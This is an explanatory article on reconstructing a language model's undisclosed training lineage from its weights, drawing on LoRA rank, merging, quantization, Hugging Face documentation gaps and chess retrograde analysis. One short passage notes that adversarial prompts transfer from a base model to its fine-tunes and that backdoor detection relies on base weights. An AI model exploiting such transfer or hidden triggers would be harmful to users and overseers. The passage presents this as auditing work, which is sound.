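# Inferring a Model's Undisclosed Fine-Tuning History from Its Weights

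## Fine-tuning, weights and the undisclosed past

Inferring a model's fine-tuning history from its weights means working out how a finished AI model was trained. This is necessary when a developer releases a model without a record of its training, or with a record that nobody can check. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what a model does. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices, and a saved copy of the whole set is called a checkpoint. People who download an "open-weight" model get a checkpoint, a few settings files and whatever documentation the uploader wrote. If the documentation leaves out part of the training, they have to try to infer it from the weights.

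### What one training step does

Training repeats a single operation. The software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the wanted ones. It then computes a gradient for every weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose and the others stayed put. Each weight moves a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

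If a weight of 0.500 has a gradient of 3 and the learning rate is 0.001, a training step overwrites it with 0.497. Someone who later reads 0.497 in the file cannot tell from that number alone whether the weight was 0.500 with a gradient of 3 or 0.498 with a gradient of 1. Inferring the history may be possible only because each step changes many weights together and starts where the previous one stopped, so a modest amount of further training usually leaves a model close to its starting point.

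### From random numbers to a release

Pretraining, the first stage, starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens. The pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers. After that, most developers add preference training or reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rates the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also merge several models into one. Finally, many quantize the model by rounding each weight to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

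*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of one such sequence, for a family of open models from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The team began with its own earlier models, which it had trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. It trained the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. It then applied supervised fine-tuning, a second supervised stage for long inputs, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, preference training, and finally a stage meant to align the model with a published charter of values. The 70-billion-parameter model skipped that last stage. Because the team released checkpoints along the way, anyone can subtract one checkpoint's weights from the next's to see what changed between them.

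*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a less linear route. Its developers used reinforcement learning to make separate expert models for search, tool use, scientific reasoning and other work, merged their weights into one model, and then did more supervised fine-tuning on it. A simple list of stages can't describe this history, because it branches and rejoins.

A model's training history consists of its base model, the later training stages in order, and the data and method used in each stage. The base model is the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. Fine-tuning here means any further training of an already trained model, so training the earlier Apertus on the 4 trillion extra tokens counts as fine-tuning. A child is a model trained from its parent's weights, and siblings are models that share a parent.

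### Four ways to derive one model from another

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix, trains two thin matrices beside it, and adds their product to the original. The example below shows a small matrix before and after a rank-1 LoRA update, the lowest rank possible, with the weight difference (fine-tuned minus base, entry by entry) on the right.

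```
      base                 fine-tuned              difference
 0.50 -0.20  0.10      0.52 -0.19  0.09      0.02  0.01 -0.01
 0.30  0.40 -0.60      0.26  0.38 -0.58     -0.04 -0.02  0.02
-0.10  0.70  0.20     -0.04  0.73  0.17      0.06  0.03 -0.03
```

The fine-tuned matrix looks ordinary on its own, but in its difference from the base matrix, the second row is −2 times the first and the third row is 3 times the first. The rows are multiples of each other because the whole difference is one column (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) multiplied by one row (0.2, 0.1, −0.1). Such a matrix has rank one, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. An auditor who has the base can measure the rank of the difference. In a matrix of realistic size, 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at rank 16 can alter all 16.8 million entries while training only 131,072 numbers. Full fine-tuning doesn't force the difference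 to have low rank.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, most simply by averaging them. Suppose another model fine-tuned from the same base has 0.46 in the top left corner, where the model above has 0.52. An equal merge has 0.49 there. This differs from the base by −0.01, the average of the two models' changes, +0.02 and −0.04. Fine-tuning the base once, with no merge, could just as easily have produced that value.

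Quantization also obscures the effects of fine-tuning. Rounding the fine-tuned matrix to the nearest 0.05 eliminates five of the nine differences and changes the other four to plus or minus 0.05, so the simple relation between the rows is lost.

Distillation differs from the other methods because it passes on behaviour without passing on weights. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student started from random numbers, subtracting the teacher's weights from its own yields nothing meaningful. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) count a fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned (stripped of weights that matter little) or quantized copy as a descendant. They count a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it mimics the teacher's outputs perfectly. OpenAI has alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, used wide-scale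 distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Finding no shared ancestry between the two companies' weights would not disprove the allegation, since distillation need not leave any.

### The missing record

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders name a base model on the model card, the page describing each model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that this entry is optional and self-reported, and that no mechanism exists to verify it.

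*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that over 60% lacked information about their heritage. At least 36% had no model card. Many of the cards that did give heritage information named only the original foundation model and omitted the generations in between. From 500 cards read by hand, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen estimated that fewer than half of the cards with heritage information named the actual parent, which would mean that at most about a fifth of all models have a documented parent.

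More recently, *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found base-model information on only 25.8%. This is lower than Horwitz and colleagues' figure, but it does not show that documentation got worse, because Horwitz and colleagues had a language model read the text of the cards, while *TensorDex* counted metadata tags. Base models, which have no parent to name, explain few of the gaps, because *TensorDex* found that 99.6% of the models on the site are fine-tuned derivatives. Popular models are somewhat better documented, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lack the information. The tags that do exist may be wrong, because users often copy metadata from other repositories.

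Training data and methods are disclosed little more often than ancestry. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found datasets declared for about 39% and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for about 25%. Documentation is also incomplete for the base models from which others are fine-tuned. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 27 open-weight releases on 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining, and the average release met 5.19. Later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones; DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. An auditor who traces a model to a well-known base may therefore still know very little about how that base was pretrained.

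Much of this missing documentation looks like neglect. The producers surveyed in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) mostly named time pressure (65.7%) and technical complexity (40.0%) as obstacles to documenting their models. Only 13.2% mentioned competitive disadvantage and 10.5% proprietary concerns. Those last two figures may be too low, because a company that deliberately hides its base model has little reason to admit it in a survey. Still, an auditor should not assume that an empty model card means the producer is hiding something.

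### Who wants to know

Licence holders have the most obvious interest in tracing a model's descent. A developer may release a base model on conditions that bind anyone who builds on it, and enforcing them means identifying both direct and indirect descendants. Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, is an example of how such descent comes to light at present. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, Moonshot's model family, and pressed Cursor, which then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. Without those references to Kimi, users might not have questioned the model's origin.

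Paperwork would rarely have helped. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that the licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models it checked that were labelled with a permissive licence, one that allows free reuse on conditions such as crediting the source. Owners of training data also worry that somebody trained on their material without permission.

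Companies that pay a vendor to fine-tune a specified base model are another group. They want to confirm that the delivered model and its later updates descend from that base. Ogawa and colleagues point out that these buyers can often use the finished model only through an API, which returns outputs while the weights stay on the vendor's machines. Such buyers can't use weight analysis unless the contract requires the vendor to hand over the weights.

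Safety auditors care which base model a model was fine-tuned from because related models tend to share flaws. Ogawa and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial prompts (inputs built to make a model misbehave) transfer better to a fine-tuned model when an attacker develops them on its pretrained base than on an unrelated model. They also cite a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger. The method relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them, so an auditor who cannot identify the base may be unable to rely on this test.

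### What the auditor holds

Researchers often advertise a method as working from "weights alone". The phrase covers quite different situations, depending on which models' weights the auditor has and what else they can use. Strictly weights-only evidence is what the auditor computes from the stored numbers without running the model on any input.

| The auditor holds | What the stored numbers allow |
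|---|---|
| Only the suspect checkpoint | Statistics of each matrix: spread, outliers, rank |
| The suspect and its base model | The weight difference: its size, its rank, which layers changed |
| The suspect and sibling checkpoints | Distances between models; sometimes an estimate of the missing parent |
| The suspect and candidate training data | No more than before, until the auditor runs the model on the data |

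An auditor who has only the suspect model cannot compute a weight difference, and the small matrix above shows how much is lost without one. Many base models are public, so the auditor can often download the likely parents and compare their weights with the suspect's. That doesn't work if the real parent was an internal checkpoint that its developer never published.

Even when the base model is available, a method may need more than the two checkpoints. Thakur and Khoury decide whether a suspect and a reference model share ancestry by comparing their similarity score with the scores of models known to be independent of the reference. Working from "weights alone" in their case therefore also requires a set of independent models with the same architecture.

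When the base model is unavailable, other models fine-tuned from it can partly substitute for it. Horwitz and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered a pretrained model's weights from a small number of its LoRA fine-tunes. Their own method arranges a collection of checkpoints into a family tree without using any data, but it must be given whether each model's training was broad, as in pretraining, or specialised. This is usually easy to guess, but the method does not get it from the weights.

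To learn whether a model has seen a candidate text, an auditor normally runs the model on it and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Ogawa and colleagues reconstruct model family trees entirely from such probabilities, without opening the weights, assuming that the auditor already knows every task used for fine-tuning. Such findings can be good evidence, but they don't come from the weights alone, and they depend on the auditor having thought of the right data to try.

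### The order of the questions

An auditor takes the questions in an order that follows from what each answer needs.

1. Which base? Every weight difference depends on this choice, and the official pretrained model is not always the best answer. Lan and colleagues took five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and stored each as a compressed difference. Measured from the official pretrained base, this saved 29% of the space; measured from the closest relative of each variant, it saved 47%.
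2. What kind of last step? Full fine-tuning, LoRA, merging and quantization affect the numbers differently, and the most recent operation has had the least written over it.
3. What data? A weight difference reflects the training examples only through the gradients they produced, summed over many steps.
4. What behaviours did the training add? For a safety auditor this may be the only question that matters, and it does not always have to wait for the other three. An auditor with the base in hand can look for what changed without knowing which dataset changed it.

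## How chess players reconstruct a game from a position

Chess players worked on a problem like the auditor's long before language models existed. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) lists what a chess position leaves out: the moves that produced it, the pieces that have disappeared, and any promotions, in which a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. Retrograde analysis means deducing which moves led, or could have led, to a position. The solver may have to find the last move, reconstruct the whole game, or determine whether a particular bishop began as a pawn.

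The World Federation for Chess Composition's *Codex of Chess Compositions* (2019) defines a position as legal if some sequence of moves from the starting position can reach it, however badly both sides played.

Letters a to h name the board's columns, called files, starting from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name its rows, called ranks, starting from White's side. White's pawns start on rank 2 and move up the board, and Black's start on rank 7 and move down. A king under attack is in check, and a player may never end a turn with their own king in check.

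### The other meaning of the term

Computer scientists also use "retrograde analysis" to mean a way of calculating best play, and Chess Programming Wiki's *Retrograde Analysis* gives both meanings. The calculation starts from positions where the game is over and works backward. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes it with two growing sets of positions, those where the player to move can force a win within i single moves and those where that player will lose within i. A position joins the winning set at the next round if at least one move from it leads into the losing set, and it joins the losing set if every move from it leads into the winning set.

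Programmers build endgame databases this way. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the champion checkers program Chinook owed much of its strength to a database of endings with eight pieces. Such a database gives the outcome of a position under perfect play, but not the moves that led to it. Pricope points out that ordinary chess engines don't help either, because they search forward for strong moves and don't recover which pieces were captured or when a square was free. From here on, retrograde analysis means reconstructing the past.

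### A last move, worked out

Éric Angelini published the following problem in the magazine *Europe Echecs* in April 1995. It is Black's turn, and the solver must find White's last move. The boards below show one corner at four moments, starting with the given position and going back in time. They omit pieces that don't move during this sequence. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's (K king, q queen, b bishop, n knight, P and p pawns).

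```
   given position    before Kf5xe5     before f4xg3      before g2-g4
   e f g h           e f g h           e f g h           e f g h
5  K . . .        5  n K . .        5  n K . .        5  n K . .
4  . . . .        4  . . . .        4  . p P .        4  . p . .
3  . q p b        3  . q p b        3  . q . b        3  . q . b
2  . . . .        2  . . . .        2  . . . .        2  . . P .
```

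White's king must have made the last move, so it came to e5 from one of the eight adjacent squares. On any of those squares, it would have been in check from two black pieces at once. Black moves one piece per turn, so a double check normally requires a piece to give check from its new square while opening a line for another piece to give check. No black move could have produced the double check on seven of the eight squares, so the solver can rule those out.

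The remaining square is f5, where the attackers would have been the queen on f3 and the bishop on h3. An en passant capture makes this possible. When a pawn advances two squares on its first move and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced one square, but only on the next turn. If Black's pawn on f4 captured a white pawn on g4 this way, it landed on g3, and both f4 and g4 became empty in one move. That opened the file for the queen and the diagonal for the bishop.

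So Black's last move was f4xg3 (the x marks a capture), and White's move before it must have been g2-g4, since en passant is legal only after a double step. Before g2-g4, nothing stood between the bishop on h3 and White's king on f5, so White was in check, and the pawn move blocked it. The bishop can't have just moved to h3, because it would have come either from g4, where it was already attacking the king, or through g2, where the white pawn stood. Another black piece must have moved off g4 and uncovered the check. No piece in the given position can have done that, so White must have captured it later, and White's only capture after that point was on e5. The piece must have been a knight, because only a knight can get from g4 to e5 in one move.

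White's last move was therefore king from f5 to e5, capturing a knight. The solver now knows four consecutive moves. The knight may or may not have captured something when it landed on e5, but the argument works either way.

### Proof games

A proof game is a complete sequence of legal moves from the starting position to a given position. Any such game proves the position legal. Composers also set proof games as puzzles, giving the position and the number of moves. Elkies and Stanley, in *Chess and Mathematics*, count such a puzzle as sound only if the game is unique, meaning that both the moves and their order are fixed. A few puzzles have more than one solution by design.

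One example, by G. Schweig from 1938, is short enough to follow without a board. After four moves by each side, the position matches the starting one except that White's knight is missing from b1, Black's knight from b8 and Black's pawn from e7, and Black's d-pawn has moved to d6. White's knight went to c3, d5, e7 and g8, taking the pawn and then Black's other knight. Black's knight from b8 went through d7 and f6 and recaptured on g8, where it now looks as if it had never moved. The more obvious sequence, in which White's knight takes the pawn and then the knight on b8 and is captured there, is impossible. White had to make all four moves with that knight, and a knight changes square colour each time it moves, so it must have finished on a light square like b1, whereas b8 is dark.

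Elkies and Stanley give a similar deception by R. Müller from 1985, in which White's queen stands on its home square, d1. Black captured the original queen there, and the current one is a pawn that promoted on a8 and then moved to d1. A solver who assumes that every piece that looks untouched is untouched will never find the game.

Very simple positions can have more than one history. In the quickest checkmate in chess, each side makes two moves. White advances the f-pawn and the g-pawn, while Black advances the e-pawn and then gives mate with the queen. The final position shows how far each pawn went but not which of White's two pawns moved first, because both orders lead to the same board.

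Published proof games make positions seem more informative than they usually are. Composers search for positions with a single solution and discard the rest. They also tell the solver the length of the game. Without a stated length, no position would have a unique game, since both players could start by moving a knight out and back. In a 1976 problem by Tibor Orbán, reaching the position in three and a half moves is easy, and the only difficulty is taking exactly four.

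### Why the deduction works

Solvers rely on knowing the position every game starts from and exactly what each piece may do. They also rely on changes that can't be undone, since pawns never move backward and captured pieces never return to the board. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is allowed only if neither has moved before, so a king that has moved can never castle, even if it returns to its starting square.

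Pawns are especially useful because they change file only by capturing. A white pawn that started on the b-file and now stands on the e-file has made at least three captures. If Black is missing only three pieces, that pawn made all of White's captures. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) applies the same count to moves taken back, or "unmoves". In an unmove, a piece steps back, and if the move was a capture, the captured piece reappears on the square the capturing piece just left. Each side can take back only as many captures as the other side has pieces missing.

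This kind of accounting can establish the order of events as well as their number. The Problemist, a chess-problem magazine, explains a problem that T. R. Dawson published in 1914, in which White must find a mate in two moves. Black's last move was either a king move from d7 or f7, or a pawn move from d7 to d5 or f7 to f5. The king can't have come from d7 or f7, because White's pawn on e6 attacks both squares and can't have given check on the previous move. White's pawns have made ten captures, which account for every missing black piece, including the bishop that began on c8. That bishop couldn't have left c8 to be captured until the d-pawn moved. The d-pawn therefore moved earlier, and Black's last move was f7-f5, so White may capture en passant.

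Deducing a game's history can be hard even when the rules are exact. Brunner and colleagues proved that deciding whether a position on an n by n chessboard can arise from a starting array is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem can be solved with memory that grows only as some power of n, but it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way, and no fast method for it is known. Their proof uses pawns to wall in lines of pieces so that the position can be traced back to a starting array only if a sliding-token puzzle of the same difficulty can be solved. They also cite earlier examples of legal positions that are exponentially many moves apart, so even a correct history may be too long to write out. The theorem concerns ever larger boards and doesn't settle how hard the problem is on an ordinary board, where specialist software already solves proof games.

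### What to do when nobody can tell

Sometimes no one can prove from a position whether a king has moved. Problem composers still need an answer because White's winning plan may depend on it, so the WFCC codex includes default assumptions. A player may castle unless someone can prove that castling is illegal, but may capture en passant on the first move only if someone can prove that the last move was the required double step. The stricter rule for en passant seems sensible, since a particular double step is usually only one of many possible last moves.

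The two defaults can conflict. In a 1922 problem by W. Langstaff, Black has just moved either the king or rook, which rules out castling, or the g-pawn two squares, which lets White capture it en passant. The position doesn't show which move was played. Under a convention called partial retrograde analysis, the solution has a separate part for each possible history. In Langstaff's problem, White has one mate in two if Black moved the king or rook, and a different one if Black moved the pawn.

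Occasionally, two castling moves exclude each other and splitting the solution into cases doesn't work. The codex then treats whichever castling move comes first as legal. This rule keeps the puzzle solvable but provides no evidence of what happened earlier in the game. Langstaff's kind of answer is more useful to an auditor because it covers both possible histories and what follows from each.

### How exclusions go wrong

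Finding one possible history is much easier than ruling out all the others. Pricope separates three tasks that need different proofs. Showing that a position can arise in 45 single moves takes only one legal game of that length. Showing that the last six moves were forced requires an argument that covers every possible game. Showing that exactly two last moves are possible requires a game for each and an argument that rules out every other last move.

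Pricope gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twelve such problems, with two attempts at each without tools and two in which it could run code. The model gave the correct final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without code and 6 of 24 with it. Pricope chose most of the problems because the model had already failed them, so these rates are a poor guide to its general ability, and its faulty arguments are more informative.

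In one case, the model found a legal game of 47 single moves and concluded that the required 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's route. In the 45-move game, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. In another case, the model ruled out a king's starting square because the king would have been in check there, but a king may begin a turn in check if it ends the turn out of check. Both times, the model applied a restriction that holds at one moment to a different moment. It also gave weak support for correct answers, with a complete proof for only one of the four correct forced endings it found with code.

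### Weights in place of a board

No published work appears to apply chess retrograde analysis to model weights. The comparison below is an analogy for organising an investigation, and nobody has tested it as a method.

| Chess | Models |
|---|---|
| Position on the board | Weights in the checkpoint |
| Starting array | Base model |
| Legal move | Training step |
| Legal position | Weights that some training from the base could produce |
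| Quantities that change in one direction, such as captures | Statistics that tend to drift in one direction during training |
| Number of moves, which the composer states | Number of training steps, which developers often leave out |

Three rules carry over from chess. The first is that an auditor should list the rival histories before testing any of them. Suppose the difference between a suspect model and its base has rank 16 in every matrix. This could result from a single LoRA run at rank 16, two successive LoRA runs at rank 8, or full fine-tuning followed by compression that kept only the 16 strongest directions of the difference. An auditor who considers only the single run will find that it fits the evidence and may not notice that the other two histories fit as well.

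The list should also allow for different orders of events. If a released model has coarsely rounded weights and its difference from the base shows no low-rank pattern, someone may still have used LoRA, because later rounding could have hidden the pattern. Ruling out LoRA here would be the same mistake as ruling out a bishop's move because of a pawn that only blocked its path later.

The auditor should then look for quantities that change in only one direction, because these can establish the order of events, as the capture of the c8 bishop did in Dawson's problem. One candidate is kurtosis, a measure of how extreme a matrix's outlying values are. These measures are less dependable than the rule that pawns never move backward, because a statistic that usually rises during training may fall under an unusual learning rate or dataset.

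The last rule is to claim only what all the surviving histories have in common. Pricope states the chess version in set notation. Let H be the set of all legal games that end in the given position. A sequence of k moves is proved to be the ending only if

last k moves of h = the proposed sequence, for every game h in H

One of Pricope's problems, by Nikolai Beluhov and Andrey Frolkin, has exactly two possible last moves. In both, a white pawn captures on c8 and promotes to a rook, but the captured piece is a rook in one and a knight in the other. A solver can be certain that the pawn captured and promoted, but not which piece it captured. Similarly, all three histories in the rank-16 example produce a change confined to 16 directions per matrix. Not all of them involve a single training run, or even LoRA, so the auditor can't report either as established.

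The order of fine-tuning updates can be undecidable for the same reason as the order of moves in the two-move checkmate. If a developer trains two LoRA updates separately on the same base and adds both to it, the sum is the same whichever is added first, apart from rounding, so no analysis of the final weights will recover the order.

H must also contain at least one game, because if it is empty, any statement about "every game in H" is trivially true. Chess solvers guard against this with a proof game, a legal sequence of moves from the starting position to the position being studied. The closest equivalent for an auditor is to apply the supposed kind of training to the supposed base model and check whether the result resembles the suspect model. If it does, the supposed history is possible, but other histories are not ruled out.

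### Where the comparison fails

A chess position has a limited number of possible previous moves, and a patient solver can list them all. An auditor can't do the same for training steps, because each weight could have had any of a great many nearby values one step earlier, and billions of weights change together. The auditor has to list kinds of training stage instead, and that list can be incomplete without anyone noticing.

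Chess solvers also know the rules and the starting position, which is the same in every ordinary game. Auditors usually don't know the training data, the learning rate or the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights), and they may not know the starting weights either.

The most serious difference from chess is that almost no set of weights is impossible. A white pawn on the first rank proves that no legal game led to the position, but somebody could have trained a model toward almost any set of weights, or simply written the numbers into the file. An auditor can therefore firmly exclude a history only by assuming something about the method. For example, a single LoRA run at rank 16 can't produce a weight difference of rank 40, rounding aside, but this excludes only that kind of run. Most other exclusions mean only that a history would be very surprising.

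Chess solvers can ignore whether a move is plausible, as long as it is legal. In the solution to Angelini's problem, White passes up a chance to capture the queen, and the solution is still correct. An auditor can reasonably consider what developers normally do, and will often have to, because ruling out only the impossible histories leaves too many candidates. But custom is weaker evidence than the numbers, especially when a developer is trying to conceal something, so a report should show which of its exclusions depend on custom.

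## What training erases and what it preserves

To reverse a model's training, an auditor would have to recover the weights as they stood one training step earlier, then the step before that, and so on back to the base model. This is possible in theory for one common form of training, but it fails in practice. The reasons it fails indicate which questions about the model's past an auditor can still hope to answer.

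### Running the steps backward

Developers usually compute each gradient from a small batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many add momentum, which means that the software keeps a velocity for every weight, built up from its recent gradients, and moves the weight by that velocity:

new velocity = g × old velocity − (1 − g) × gradient

new weight = old weight + learning rate × new velocity

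The decay g is slightly below 1, often 0.9. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) showed how to undo both lines in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. Suppose a weight of 0.500 has a velocity of −1 and a gradient of 2, with g at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. The new velocity is −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1, and the weight moves to 0.489. Someone who has these two new values can recover the old weight by computing 0.489 − 0.01 × (−1.1) = 0.500. The gradient at 0.500 on the same batch is 2 again, so they can solve the first line for the old velocity: (−1.1 + 0.2) / 0.9 = −1. Repeating this leads back to the first step of training.

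The procedure needs the final velocity, every batch in its original order, the loss function, and the learning rate and decay at each step. Released models include neither the velocity nor the data. The auditor needs the velocity to reverse even the last step, and the data to compute the gradients for any step.

Training without momentum is no easier to reverse. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) lists plain SGD among the methods that cannot be reversed in general. Each step used the gradient at the old weight, which is unknown. Sometimes we can't recover the old weight even if we know the loss function and learning rate. For example, if the loss is ½(w − 1)² and the learning rate is 1, a single step takes every starting weight to 1.

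### The lost bits

Even with the complete training record, an auditor using ordinary computer arithmetic could not accurately run training backward. A computer stores each velocity in a fixed number of binary digits, so multiplication can lose information. Halving either 1010 or 1011, for example, drops the last digit and leaves 101, so the original number cannot be recovered from the result. Multiplying by 0.9 loses less, but still loses some information at every step. Each division by 0.9 on the backward run enlarges the error, and 10,000 divisions would enlarge it by a factor of more than 10^457.

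On average, one multiplication by g destroys

log₂(1/g) bits per weight

Each weight loses 1 bit per step when g is 0.5, 0.152 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.029 bits when it is 0.98. At 0.9, a run of 10,000 steps destroys about 1,520 bits per weight, while the released file stores only 16 or 32. For a model with 8 billion weights, the loss is roughly 1.5 terabytes, compared with a 16-gigabyte checkpoint. Maclaurin and colleagues saved the bits that would have been lost, which let them reverse training exactly. At g = 0.9, this took about 1/200 of the memory needed to store every intermediate state. The method only works for someone who planned for it before training began.

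Reversing training step by step requires the 1,520 bits, but that figure doesn't measure how many different histories are possible. The starting checkpoint held only 16 or 32 bits per weight, and anyone who has it, along with the data and settings, can run the training forward again. REPLAY, the algorithm from the metagradient work, relies on this. It saves a few states and reruns training from the nearest one whenever it needs an earlier state. With its tuning constant set to 10, it can visit all the states of a 10,000-step run in reverse order using the compute of five runs, while storing on the order of 40 states. A developer could use the same idea to check its own records, but an outside auditor usually lacks the data.

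Setting g to exactly 1 would destroy no bits, but it would also remove the gradient from the velocity rule above, so the model would learn nothing. Training that converges must lose information. In the ideal case, optimisation takes every starting point to the same optimum, which Maclaurin and colleagues describe as "a many-to-one mapping with no hope of inversion". Real training falls short of that ideal by different amounts, and in a linear model we can calculate exactly how much information about the starting point survives.

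### What survives in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Let X be a matrix with one training example per row, y the list of target outputs, and θ₀ the starting weights. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is always a sum of multiples of the rows of X. Training can therefore move the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. With a small enough learning rate, it ends at

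θ = θ₀ + X⁺(y − Xθ₀)

The bracket contains the starting model's error on each example. X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, converts those errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them (or comes as close as possible, if no weights fit every example). Rearranging gives

θ = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)θ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of weights unchanged. The first term depends only on the data. The second is the part of the starting weights at right angles to every training input, and it survives untouched. Training overwrites the rest of the start completely. The learning rate and the number of steps appear nowhere in the formula, so the endpoint of a finished run holds no trace of them.

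*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to several tasks in a row. The weights that solve a task perfectly form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and training on the task moves the model to the nearest point in that set.

A model with two weights shows how the order of training matters here. The model starts at (0, 0). Task A requires w₁ = 1, and task B requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Training on A moves the model to (1, 0), the nearest point where w₁ is 1. The weights now sum to 1, but B requires 2, so training on B adds 0.5 to each and the model ends at (1.5, 0.5). Training on B first moves the model from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which already satisfies A, so training on A afterwards changes nothing.

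| Training from (0, 0), each stage to convergence | Final weights |
|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) |
| A, then B | (1.5, 0.5) |
| B, then A | (1, 1) |
| B only | (1, 1) |
| A and B together | (1, 1) |

An auditor who knows the starting point and both tasks can conclude from (1.5, 0.5) that A came before B. The point (1, 1) is consistent with three histories, all of which include training on B, so the auditor can report training on B but can't tell whether the model was ever trained on A.

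The conclusion about (1.5, 0.5) also depends on having the right starting point. Training on B alone also reaches (1.5, 0.5) if it begins at (1, 0) or anywhere else on the line w₁ − w₂ = 1, so an auditor who assumed the wrong base would report a stage of fine-tuning that never happened.

The order is visible in (1.5, 0.5) because training on B partly undid A, leaving w₁ at 1.5 when A requires 1. When two tasks don't interfere, the final weights don't depend on their order. For example, if a task C requires w₂ = 1, its input is at right angles to A's, and training on A and C in either order ends at (1, 1).

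Repeating the datasets has a similar effect. If a developer keeps alternating between A and B, the model moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), then to (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.75) and (1, 0.75), and each full round halves the remaining distance to (1, 1). An auditor is therefore more likely to recover the order if the developer trained on each dataset once, in separate stages, than if they mixed or repeated the datasets.

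With many tasks, the order can matter a lot. Tsipory and colleagues compared random orders with greedy ones, which always pick the task whose solutions lie farthest from the current weights. Greedy orders usually reduced the average error faster in their experiments, but they also constructed collections of tasks where a greedy order that uses each task once leaves a substantial average error, however many tasks there are. They also note that the weights can stay far from the smallest solution shared by all the tasks even when the error on every task has almost vanished. Good scores on every suspected dataset therefore don't mean that the weights have lost evidence of the training order.

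More recent theory extends this geometric description beyond linear regression. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) applies the same description, in which training moves the weights to the nearest solution, to linear classification, and bounds how much a model forgets when its tasks arrive in random order. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends it to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. That result holds in the limit of a very small regularisation penalty on the weights. A deep network's solution sets are also curved, so no simple formula gives the nearest point. For language models, which seldom fit their training text perfectly, the linear example is a guide to what can happen but can't be used to predict the final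 weights.

### When the start disappears

The starting point could influence the result of training on task B because many pairs of weights solve it. Adding a penalty of 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error makes the loss strictly convex, which here means that it has a single lowest point. Training to convergence reaches that point from every start. For B, that point is about (0.95, 0.95), whether or not the developer trained on A first. Training on B and then A ends at about (0.91, 0), the same point as training on A alone. The auditor can therefore tell which task came last but can learn nothing about earlier training.

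Language-model developers usually apply a similar penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In AdamW, a widely used optimiser, one step multiplies the old weights by (1 − learning rate × weight decay) before adding the new update. After T steps at a constant rate, the share of the starting weights still present in the sum is

(1 − learning rate × weight decay)^T

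*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay in language-model training. With that weight decay, pretraining for 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 would leave less than a millionth of the random initial weights in the final weights. Fine-tuning for another 3,000 steps at 0.00001 would leave 99.7% of the base model. The calculation is rough, because the updates themselves depend on where training started, but it shows why weight decay removes much more of the random start than of the base model.

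The same arithmetic applies to the data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat the final weights as a moving average of past updates, with a window of about 1 / (learning rate × weight decay) steps. The window is about 33,000 steps for the pretraining run above and a million for the fine-tuning run, far longer than that run actually lasted. They measured the loss of finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on their own training batches in the order the models had first seen them. Loss on the early batches was about as high as on text the models had never seen.

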